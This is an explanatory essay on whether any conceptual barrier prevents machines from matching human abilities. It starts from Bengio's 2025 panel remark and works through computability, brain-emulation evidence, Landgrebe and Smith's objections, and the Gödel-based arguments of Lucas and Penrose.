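# Is there a conceptual barrier to building machines that can do virtually anything humans can do?

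## What did Bengio claim, and what would count as a conceptual barrier?

General machine intelligence is the ability of a machine, or one system of machines, to do nearly the whole range of tasks people can do. Most researchers and companies call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They disagree about when it will arrive, and some think it already has. There is also an older dispute about whether such a machine is possible at all. Logicians, physicists, biologists and philosophers have offered reasons to think it is not. Some reasons rest on theorems about computation, and others on the nature of living things or the meaning of words like "understand".

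In November 2025 the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), said he saw no conceptual reason why people could not eventually build machines that do almost everything people do. Testing that claim requires knowing exactly what he said, which is not straightforward, and what sort of argument would prove him wrong.

### The panel of 6 November 2025

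Bengio was speaking at the Financial Times' Future of AI Summit in London with five other winners of the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. They were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Fei-Fei Li, who built the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures; Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia; and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. The moderator, Madhumita Murgia, asked how long machine intelligence would take to equal a human's. Huang answered that "we're already there" and that the question was academic. Hinton expected that within twenty years a machine would always win a debate. Bengio's remark was a reply to Dally, who thought this was the wrong question and doubted that AI would ever be creative or empathetic.

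Bengio's remark circulates in two wordings. The stronger one, with "virtually anything" and "no conceptual barrier", comes from Pace's *Artificial intelligence as human, experts*, an article for the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Pace translated the Financial Times' report into Italian, and a machine translated the Italian back into English. The Singju Post, a website that publishes transcripts, has "pretty much everything we can do" and "no conceptual reason". Morris (2025) quotes nearly the same English in *Why Some AI Leaders Say Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. So "barrier" is almost certainly a translator's word, though a fair one.

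A more important change turned a specific admission about spatial and robotic abilities into a vague one about machines in general. In the transcript, the speaker concedes that machines are lagging "on the spatial and robotic side". Morris replaces those words with an ellipsis and prints "lacking" instead of "lagging". Pace has "some capabilities" missing, without specifying which.

Sources also disagree about who was speaking. The Singju Post's transcript attributes the whole passage to LeCun, but its speaker labels look swapped. It attributes the remark that human-level AI is "not going to be an event" to Bengio, whereas Pace and Irene (2025), in *AI leaders say machines now match or surpass humans in key cognitive tasks*, attribute it to LeCun. A moment later, the transcript also gives Bengio the remark that human and machine intelligence are "built for different purposes", which Morris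 credits to Li. Pace, Morris and Irene all name Bengio as the speaker of the disputed passage, and so does Mindplex's *AI experts discuss AGI timeline at Future of AI Summit* (2025). These outlets may all rely on the one Financial Times report, so they should not count as four independent sources.

The content of the passage is better evidence of who is speaking. The speaker points to the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can plan and complete, and extrapolates that they will reach the level of an employee in about five years. Bengio had used the same argument in a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, citing a finding by the evaluation group METR that this length was doubling every seven months. The recording could confirm the speaker's identity. The chapter list in Video Highlight's *The Minds of Modern AI* places the question about human-level intelligence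 thirty minutes in.

In his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from 2023, Bengio argued that scientists agree that brains are biological machines, and that there is "no evidence of inherent impossibility" in building machines at least as intelligent. He also agreed that AI was missing fundamental pieces, and allowed that there might be a major obstacle nobody yet sees. A year later, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wrote that the remaining gaps might need new breakthroughs, and concluded only that nobody can rule out AGI on scientific grounds. He did not say that only practical gaps remain. His reasons support the claim that he knows of no barrier, which is weaker than the claim that none exists. He was even less committal about timing, telling the panel that the planning trend covers only one category of engineering tasks, that there is a lot of uncertainty,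 and that people should be agnostic and avoid big claims.

The panel remark goes further than his essays in one respect, though. In 2024, Bengio defined AGI as matching a human expert at basically any cognitive task, and he explicitly excluded problems that require physical action. On the panel, he included robotics among the things machines would eventually do. This wider claim is more interesting to test. Because he qualified it with "pretty much", an objector has to show that machines could never do something substantial, not just a single odd task.

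### What a computer can compute

Several of the best-known objections start from a mathematical result about what computers cannot do. Following them takes three ideas.

An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions that someone could carry out mechanically, without insight or luck. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing made this idea precise by describing an imaginary device, now called a *Turing machine*. It has a tape divided into squares, as long as it needs to be, and a head that sits over one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a finite table of rules specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next (or whether to stop).

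A very small Turing machine can add one to a number in binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. The head starts on the rightmost digit. If it reads a 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine changes the last two 1s to 0s, then changes the 0 to their left to a 1 and stops. The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve.

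In mathematics, a function assigns exactly one output to each input. It is *computable* if some Turing machine, given any of those inputs, eventually stops with the right output on its tape. "Add one" is computable, and so is any function an ordinary computer can work out, since a computer is in effect a Turing machine with a limited tape. This includes the functions computed by neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI, when they run on digital chips, because each step is arithmetic even if people understand little of the network as a whole.

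Some functions are not computable. The standard example, the halting problem, derives from Turing's work. It asks for a way to determine, given the text of any program and an input for it, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. D loops forever if H answers that the program stops, and stops if H answers that it doesn't. When D is run on its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers. H is therefore wrong about D, so no program can answer correctly in every case.

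This is a proven limit on computers, but by itself it doesn't count against Bengio's claim, because nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem either. His claim compares machines with people, so an objection to it must show both that machines cannot do a certain thing and that people can do it. The first part often comes with a proof. The second tends to get much less attention, and several famous arguments have trouble establishing it.

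### Five kinds of obstacle

A *conceptual barrier* is a reason of logic, mathematics, physics or meaning why no machine of a given kind could ever do something. A *practical gap* is an ability that machines lack now but could gain through better methods, data, hardware or bodies. People conflate at least five different obstacles that fall between these two, and some are stronger than others.

The halting problem is an example of logical or mathematical impossibility. An ordinary program that can correctly determine whether any given program will eventually stop is a contradiction in terms, like a largest whole number, so no discovery in engineering or physics will produce one.

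Something is physically impossible if the laws of nature rule it out, even if the idea involves no contradiction. For example, a machine in London cannot reply within a minute to a question from Mars, because light takes at least three minutes to cover the distance and no signal travels faster. The same limit applies to people.

A problem is *intractable* when it is computable but the resources it needs grow too fast with its size to be available in practice. The board game Go has roughly 2 × 10^170 legal positions on a full-sized board, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. A simple program could in principle find the perfect move each time by working backwards through every line of play, but in practice it would never finish. AlphaGo still beat one of the world's best players in 2016, because beating him did not require perfect play. A common weakness in arguments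 from intractability is that the proof concerns an exactly stated problem, often that of solving every possible case perfectly, which people do not solve either. Such an argument bears on Bengio's claim only if it shows that doing as well as people do is itself intractable.

Some limits are route-specific, meaning they apply to one way of building machines but not to others. In geometry, for example, a proof from 1837 shows that no method using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge can divide every angle into three equal parts. A method known since Archimedes can do it if the straightedge has two marks on it. Similarly, a limit on learning from text alone, or on networks of fixed depth, would be a barrier only for machines of that kind.

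The last kind is a *constitutive requirement*, a condition that something must meet, by definition, to count as doing an activity. A robot that marked a ballot paper flawlessly at a polling station would not have voted, because only a registered elector can vote. A change in the law could let it vote, but better robotics could not. Such a requirement can therefore be real without showing anything about what a machine can bring about in the world. The serious candidates for this kind of barrier are activities such as caring for someone, where the missing condition might be understanding or feeling rather than legal status.

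Practical gaps can be very hard to tell from any of these while they last. On the panel, Hinton recalled training a tiny language model around 1984 that learned to predict the next word, on the same basic principles as today's large ones. The idea took forty years to work well because it needed more computing power and data, and Hinton said that he and his colleagues did not know at the time that this was the problem. Li recalled trying every algorithm she could find to teach machines to recognise objects before she and her student realised that they lacked examples and set about collecting fifteen million labelled images. A researcher in 1990 could have taken either failure as a sign of a deeper problem. Decades without success are therefore rather weak evidence of a conceptual barrier, at least when nobody can say what the barrier is.

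### Three readings of "machine"

Bengio did not say what kind of "machines" he meant. On the broadest reading, a machine is anything people make, including analogue devices and perhaps even living tissue grown to a design. On a narrower reading, it is a digital computer, with any cameras and motors attached to it. On the narrowest, it is a current language model, a neural network that has learned mainly by predicting text.

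Much of the apparent disagreement among experts comes from switching between these. Fortune (2025) reported LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up language models. It also cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which over three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Both are judgements about one route, so they don't contradict Bengio. The Decoder reported that LeCun said on the panel itself that "we're missing something big still", but he also described the search for the next generation of AI as a scientific question, which means he was looking for another route.

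The systems covered by the narrowest reading also keep changing. Bengio argued on the same panel that "language model" is no longer the right name, since developers now turn these systems into agents that carry out sequences of steps and interact with other software. A limit that holds for a text predictor alone may not hold for the same network with a calculator, a memory and a way to check its output.

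Others think such systems already exist. Huang's answer to Murgia amounts to this view. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes faculty at its San Diego campus who complain that the usual tests of general intelligence demand perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody demands of an individual human. If they are right, there is no barrier on any of the three readings, because a language model running on chips is a digital computer, and a digital computer is an artefact. Impossibility carries over only from the wider readings to the narrower ones, so a proof that no artefact could do something would also rule out computers and language models, while a proof about language models would rule out only language models.

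Suppose human thinking depended on some physical process that no Turing machine could imitate. Digital computers would then fall short of people, perhaps for ever. But an artefact that used the same process might not, and Bengio would still be right on the widest reading of "machine". The ambiguity of the word also creates a problem for his argument. When Bengio calls brains "biological machines", he uses the word in its widest sense, but he mostly expects people to build digital computers. His argument therefore needs a further premise that a digital computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for its abilities.

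### Existing, being found, and being like us

Even a proof that a machine with human abilities could exist would not show that anyone could find out how to build it. In Go, for example, it is a theorem that one of the two players has a strategy that always wins, provided the rules exclude draws and endless repetition. No one knows what that strategy is. Similarly, some possible program might do everything people do, yet every practical method of searching for it might fail. Bengio spoke of what "we" would be able to build, which commits him to the stronger claim that the search can succeed. Someone could accept that the machine is possible but deny that we could find out how to build it, and that objection needs its own reply. The unseen obstacle that Bengio allowed for in 2023 could be of this kind.

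His claim is also weaker than it may sound because it concerns only what machines can do. It does not imply that they would be conscious, or that they would go about things as people do. In his 2024 essay, Bengio accepts that AI systems lack "true" intelligence if that means the way humans are intelligent, but he calls the point a distraction for his purposes, because what matters is what the systems can achieve. On the panel, Li made a similar point with aeroplanes, which fly, but not as birds do. Separating what a machine does from what goes on inside it works well for translation or chess, where one can judge the result alone. It is much less clear whether this works for the empathy that Dally had in mind, because there the inner state may be part of what people are asking for.

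## Does the physical nature of the brain show that a machine could match it?

Calling brains biological machines supports Bengio's claim about digital computers only if a computer can reproduce what matters in a brain. The usual argument that it can is based on physics. Human abilities come from the brain and the rest of the body, which are finite physical systems. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone wants. So some computer, fitted with suitable sensors and limbs, could do what people do.

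Geoffrey Hinton gave a much shorter version of the argument at a Google conference in 2019. "We humans are neural nets. What we can do, machines can do," he said, according to Synced's *Google I/O 2019* (2019). Asked whether he was 100 percent confident, Hinton said 99.9, and joked that the remaining 0.1 was the chance that we live in a simulation. His version skips a step, because the neural nets in computers are drastic simplifications of those in brains. The longer argument is meant to supply that step.

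### The premises

Few scientists dispute that human abilities have a physical source. Damage to particular parts of the brain removes particular abilities, and anaesthetics temporarily remove nearly all of them. To deny the premise, someone would have to hold that a non-physical mind affects neurons in a way that nothing artificial could copy. The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but in *The Singularity* (2010) he found little evidence for a dualism that strong, though he did not regard the matter as entirely settled. Human abilities also depend on upbringing, so a simulated newborn would have to learn a language from somebody, as a human newborn does.

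The argument depends mostly on the premise about simulation, which is easy to confuse with the original Church-Turing thesis of 1936, a better-established claim. Under that thesis, a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by mechanically following rules. Almost everyone accepts this, but it applies to brains only if brains work by following rules of that kind.

The *physical Church-Turing thesis* is the claim that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as wanted. The physicist David Deutsch gave its best-known form in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). He proposed that a universal computer working "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every physical system that could be realised in finite form. "Perfectly" means that any experiment on the simulation would give the same results,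 with the same probabilities, as the matching experiment on the system. "By finite means" requires that only a finite part of the computer moves at each step, under a rule that someone could write down in full.

Ordinary computers fail this strict test. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so a system has more possible states than a Turing machine has possible inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it could pass. This doesn't mean that simulating a brain requires a quantum computer. An ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one by multiplying matrices, though often extremely slowly, and a Turing machine can compute every function on whole numbers that Deutsch's machine can. Reproducing a brain's abilities also doesn't seem to require a perfect simulation. Neurons are noisy and respond a little differently to the same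 stimulus each time, yet people still recognise their mothers. A simulated brain should therefore keep its abilities if its errors are much smaller than that noise.

Deutsch gave his principle the same standing as the conservation of energy, a general constraint that gains support when well-tested theories satisfy it. He did not claim to have proved it, and he saw no logical reason why physical processes must be limited to what Turing machines can compute. A physical theory might, for example, predict a device that solves the halting problem, and experiments could count against that theory. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks brains rely on physics that violates Deutsch's principle, for reasons connected with Gödel's theorems.

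The argument also has to show that a machine simulating a brain could do what the brain does. A simulated calculation is a real calculation, unlike a simulated storm, which makes nothing wet. The brain controls the muscles by sending them patterns of signals, and a computer could send such patterns to a robot's motors instead.

### Emulation, evolution and replacing neurons

Chalmers turned the argument from physics into one about what people will be able to build. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its behaviour, and that such an emulation would be a human-level artificial intelligence. He measures intelligence purely by behaviour, which sets aside worries about consciousness. Penrose and the philosophers John Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus each denied that a computer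 program could capture human thought. Chalmers replies that an artificial intelligence need not be a conventional computer, and that if brains exploit exotic quantum processes, engineers could too. This reply defends Bengio's claim only if "machine" is taken in its widest sense.

The weak premise in Chalmers's argument is that people will have the capacity to emulate the brain. He supports it partly with the claim that a computer can simulate microscopic physics arbitrarily closely, but that claim is about what is possible in principle, not whether people could take the necessary measurements or have the resources to run the simulation. He also cites the general progress of science, which may not continue.

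His argument from evolution avoids that problem because it does not depend on computability. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it too, and probably faster. The argument bears on Bengio's stronger claim, that people can find such a machine, because evolution is a search that succeeded. Chalmers lists ways the argument could fail, such as if evolution needed a history too complex to duplicate, or enormous luck. Luck is harder to rule out than it looks, because anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that evolved intelligence, and so would see the same success whether it happens on one planet in ten or one in a trillion. Chalmers thinks the argument makes at least a prima facie case, and it is hard to draw a stronger conclusion from it.

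A third argument involves replacing the brain's neurons one at a time. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a version in 1980. Suppose a surgeon replaces one of your neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals they would have received anyway, so the rest of your brain works as before and your behaviour doesn't change. The surgeon then replaces the other neurons one by one. The result is an artefact with all your abilities, since no replacement removed any of them. Philosophers mostly use this story to argue about consciousness, but it also reduces the question of whether a machine could match a whole brain's abilities to whether a chip could match a single neuron.

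However, the chip must reproduce everything a neuron does to other cells, and neurons do more than pass signals across synapses, the junctions between them. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes an experiment on the roundworm *C. elegans* in which researchers activated neurons with light and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The spread often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. A replacement part would have to release and detect those chemicals, and change its connections as the original would. These requirements make the part much harder to build, but they are not a reason to think it couldn't exist.

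### What the universal approximation theorem adds

People who share Hinton's view sometimes cite a theorem about artificial neural networks. A network with one hidden layer computes g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b). It multiplies its inputs x by weights A, adds constants b, applies a simple fixed function σ to each result, and combines these using weights C. If σ is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function f on a closed, bounded range of inputs and any margin of error ε > 0, a network with enough hidden units and suitable weights and constants stays within ε of f over the whole range. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published early versions in 1989.

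The theorem covers only a range of inputs chosen beforehand, and it gives no way to find the weights. Let f be x² for inputs from 0 to 1, and let σ turn negative numbers into 0 and leave the others alone. Ten hidden units are enough to trace the curve with ten straight segments, which are never off by more than 0.0025. But for inputs above 1, the network continues its last segment, so it gives 2.9 instead of 4 for an input of 2, and 18.1 instead of 100 for an input of 10. The weights in this example can be worked out by hand because the formula is known, but nobody has a formula for what a good nurse would do next.

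Karl Weierstrass proved a similar theorem for polynomials in 1885, and nobody took it as evidence that polynomials would match human abilities. The newer theorem answers little beyond the objection that neural networks are too limited in form to represent those abilities. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) accept that representational capacity is not the obstacle, even though they believe that general machine intelligence is impossible. They object that the theorem presupposes a stable function to approximate, whereas people and their surroundings keep changing. Treating a person's whole history as part of the input makes the function stable again, but then the inputs keep growing and no fixed range contains them.

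### How much computing is enough?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse passes on one signal a second on average, that makes 10^14 events a second. It is harder to decide how many arithmetic operations a computer would need to match each event. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compared four ways of estimating the total. One of them, based on modelling the signalling and learning of neurons, gave between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second. In his summary for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does. He assumed that a powerful enough computer could in principle do this, so his figure is not evidence that one could.

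Single chips now work at such rates. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak of just over 10^15 operations a second on low-precision numbers, and its Blackwell Ultra, from 2025, has a peak of about 1.5 × 10^16. Memory is a tighter constraint. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain in real time takes about 10^14 operations a second and one to two terabytes of memory. One Blackwell Ultra is more than fast enough, but it has only 0.288 terabytes. At the same requirements per neuron, simulating a human brain would take roughly 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second and 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes. About 4,500 to 9,000 Blackwell Ultras would have that much memory, and the largest AI data centres have many more chips than that.

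In September 2026, a Chinese team reported a simulation at this scale in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). It modeled 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. It ran at 2.4 × 10^16 operations a second, only about one percent of the processors' peak rate, because much of the difficulty lies in moving and storing huge numbers of tiny signals. Simulating a network the size of the human brain is therefore now possible, but reproducing a brain's wiring is still out of reach. The model's rough layout comes from magnetic resonance scans, which cannot resolve individual synapses, so the program generates the detailed connections by rule rather than copying them from a real brain.

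### How far brain emulation has come

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They give a language model trained on a person's diary as an example of something that falls short. It might write convincingly in her style, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

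By their account, complete wiring diagrams, known as connectomes, exist only for very small animals, such as *C. elegans*, with 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 in its brain. The mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, and the largest piece densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre containing about 120,000. In a similar piece of human brain, people had fully checked the tracing of just 104 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, but at that price a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Most of the money goes on checking the tracing. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and having people correct the tracing would cost $7–21 billion.

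A map of a nervous system is also not enough to simulate it. Researchers published the map of the worm's 300 neurons in 1986, and the OpenWorm project has been trying to build a working virtual worm since 2011. Its worm can crawl, but as of 2025 it could not yet follow a chemical trail or learn. A newer model called BAAIWorm reproduces the animal's zigzag movement and some basic sensory processing. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) treats it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress to missing data, since the tools for recording and stimulating the worm's neurons on a large scale came much later than the map. Nobody has yet recorded every spike from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once.

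Work on the fruit fly has gone better, though one result received more credit than it deserved. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted a lot of attention with a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to groom off dust and then eats. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected to people calling this an upload, and Eon's own account supports the objection. According to *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a handful of output neurons in a model of the fly's brain determine which behaviour the virtual fly performs. Rules that the team picked by hand translate the activity of these neurons into commands, and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs.

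Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a much stricter test in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a network of 172,433 very simple model neurons from the map of one fly's brain and nerve cord, using an earlier model's settings without any training. In a simulated body, the network reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources placed behind walls. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, while keeping the number and type of each neuron's connections, the figure fell to 18 percent, so the behaviour depends on the fly's own wiring.

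Outside the body, only seven of fifteen known pathways behaved as the team had required in advance. The signal to jump away from a looming object did not reach the neuron that drives the jump until the researchers manually added an electrical connection missing from the map. They also wrote the rules that turn smells into firing and firing into steps. Stronger drive on one side made the model turn in the opposite direction from a real fly.

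Simulations of larger brains have so far produced neural activity but no behaviour comparable to the fly's. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* described a model of the whole mouse cortex in a resting state, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The fly simulation is so far the best evidence that simulating a nervous system can reproduce what it does, even when the model neurons are crude. However, finding a smell is much simpler than negotiating a contract, and nobody yet knows how much detail a simulation of a human brain would need.

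### Three objections from Landgrebe and Smith

Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, but they reject the argument from physics. Their first objection is that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that physics provides only incomplete models of nature outside idealised settings. This objection has little force. Deutsch would agree that his principle is unproven, but incomplete models are not evidence that nature does anything uncomputable, and Landgrebe and Smith say explicitly that they do not claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

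Their more serious objection is that nobody could ever obtain the information the simulation needs. Simulating a brain with the equations of quantum mechanics would require knowing its Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how it changes, and the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles. The brain also constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, so the simulation would have to include those exchanges too. They are surely right that no one will measure all this.

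It is far from clear that copying a brain would require measuring the exact state of its particles. Minnick and colleagues used one simple equation per neuron and did not measure the state of any fly's particles. Human abilities also cannot depend on an exact starting state, because billions of people with different brains can all talk, and they can still talk after a night's sleep or a cup of coffee. A simulation would only need to match one of the many possible brains that work. The objection still has some force because researchers do not know which details matter. If some ability depended on molecular details that no instrument could capture, copying a brain might be hopeless.

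Even that would limit only attempts to copy the brain, and a machine need not copy a brain to match its abilities. Pocket calculators do arithmetic without imitating neurons, and language models translate although nobody has written down the equations of a translator's brain. Chalmers himself listed machine learning and artificial evolution as routes alongside emulation. Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture part of what people do, such as mostly correct grammar, but deny that learning from past data can ever capture the rest in a world that keeps changing. This is a separate argument for impossibility, based on the limits of learning, and the figure of 10^26 particles does not support it.

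Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict an open environment. That's true, but people don't predict an open environment either; they respond to it. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as responding adequately to such situations without preparation, and if a brain can do this, an exact simulation of it with live senses could too. The fly experiment illustrates the difference between replaying a single course of events and responding to an environment. When Minnick and colleagues replayed the leg commands from earlier runs with the senses switched off, the fly reached 2 percent of the odour sources. With the network running and reacting to whatever the fly met, it reached 95 percent.

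### Existence, but no method, cost or date

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that simulating a brain may be possible in principle while the models it needs remain unobtainable in practice. This comes close to granting that a machine with human abilities could exist, which is what the argument from physics can establish. For digital computers, that conclusion is as secure as the physical Church-Turing thesis, which is very plausible but could be refuted by a discovery in physics. The conclusion is safer still for artefacts in general, because people are physical systems that already have these abilities, and nobody has found anything in them that only nature could produce.

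The argument does not show how to build a machine that matches the brain, and the one people eventually build may work very differently from a brain. The cost is also unknown, because it depends on the method and on how much biological detail can be left out.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He thought the bottleneck was finding the right algorithms, not hardware. The A100 partly supports this view. It reached Carlsmith's 10^15 operations a second in 2020, at least at low precision, but no software available that year could make it do most of what people do.

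## Do Gödel's theorems put human reasoning beyond machines?

Penrose bases his view that brains do something no computer can simulate on mathematical logic, not on observations of brains. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mechanical rules for doing arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. If people can see that the statement is true anyway, they seem not to be following any such rules. Unlike the halting problem, that would be a conceptual barrier for digital computers, because people could do something that computers cannot.

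### The two theorems

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover adding, multiplying and reasoning by induction about whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits this definition to David Hilbert. A computer can check a proof without understanding it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

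Let F be any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gödel's first theorem is that some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor refuted in F. His second is that F cannot prove Con(F), the arithmetical formula that expresses F's consistency.

Gödel's proof turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. It assigns each symbol a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=", so the formula 0=0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Raising the first three primes to these powers and multiplying the results gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it gets a number in the same way. One can then calculate whether the number m encodes a proof of the formula numbered n, and F can settle every particular case correctly.

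Some formulas have a gap, such as "y is even", where y marks the gap. If such a formula has number n, filling its gap with n produces a sentence, whose number we call d(n). The formula "no number is the number of a proof in F of the sentence with number d(y)" also has a gap, and its own number is k. Filling its gap with k produces the Gödel sentence G: "no number is the number of a proof in F of the sentence with number d(k)." The sentence with number d(k) is G itself, so G is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

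Suppose F did prove G. The proof would have a number, and F could confirm by calculation that this is the number of a proof of G. F would then prove both that no such number exists and that a particular number is one, so it would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, then, it does not prove G, which means that G is true. F cannot refute G either, as long as F proves only truths. (In 1936 Barkley Rosser found a slightly different sentence for which consistency is enough.)

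The second theorem follows because this argument is itself elementary reasoning about numbers, which F can carry out. F can therefore prove "if Con(F), then G". If it could also prove Con(F), it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

### The arguments of Lucas and Penrose

The Oxford philosopher John Lucas took the first theorem to show that minds are not machines. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, has four steps:

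1. A machine is a concrete version of a formal system, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, it cannot produce its own Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. So no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer could add the Gödel sentence to the machine as a new axiom, but that would make a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, which a person could also see was true. But the conclusion applies only to things that run fixed rules. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own, so even a sound version of his argument would leave Bengio right if "machine" is read widely enough to include such a thing.

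Penrose defended a similar view in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His first argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm, which amounts to a formal system F.
2. Suppose they could also know what F is, and know that it is sound, meaning that it proves only truths.
3. They would then know that F's Gödel sentence is true, although F cannot prove it.
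4. That contradicts the first supposition, so mathematicians are not using any algorithm that they could know to be sound.

This leaves open that they use an algorithm they could not know to be sound, which Penrose thought implausible. The 1994 book also contains a second argument, which most readers ignored, though Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it more interesting than the first. It can be put in terms of an imaginary mathematician, Ann:

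1. Suppose Ann's reasoning powers are exactly those of a formal system F.
2. Ann knows that her reasoning is sound. On the supposition that she is F, she can conclude that F is sound, and that it stays sound with "Ann is F" added as an axiom. Call the enlarged system F′.
3. On the same supposition, she can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. Anything Ann can conclude from "Ann is F", F′ can prove, because F′ is her reasoning plus that statement.
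5. So F′ proves its own Gödel sentence, which no sound system can do. Ann is therefore not F.

### Can anyone know that the system is consistent?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already found the gap in 1960, a year before Lucas's article appeared. A person can prove that if a given machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, but the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the person must also know that the machine is consistent. Lucas's third step depends on this knowledge, which Putnam thought a person was unlikely to have about a very complicated machine.

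People may feel sure that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but the system in question would have to capture everything human mathematicians can prove, and feeling sure is a poor guide to whether such a system is consistent. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, spent years building a system on axioms he thought were truths of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him showing that they led to a contradiction.

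Lucas replied that an inconsistent system proves every statement, and people don't assert everything, so a machine that models a mind must be consistent. However, a person can hold contradictory beliefs for years without inferring every other statement from them, and a computer program can do the same. The program's steps follow fixed rules, but its answers need not be the theorems of any consistent system. Turing made much the same point in 1947, when he noted that the theorems don't apply to a machine that isn't claimed to be infallible. Penrose tried to avoid this problem by counting only the beliefs that mathematicians regard as unassailable. But mathematicians would then have to know that all of those beliefs are true, and Frege presumably thought his axioms were unassailable before they turned out to be inconsistent.

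In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out that the argument leaves two possibilities open. A person might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one, or she might know her program but be unable to prove that it is consistent. If scientists scanned her brain and told her what she could not work out herself, she would be relying on evidence from outside her own reasoning. A machine could learn from similar evidence that it was consistent, without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

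The second argument fails at a similar point. Chalmers showed that Ann's certainty in her own soundness leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. The sentence "Ann is never certain of this sentence" shows why. If she were certain of it, she would be certain of a falsehood. If she is certain that she is never certain of a falsehood, she can conclude that she is not certain of the sentence, and hence that it is true. But having followed this argument, she is now certain of it. So no human or machine can consistently have the self-knowledge that Penrose's second step requires.

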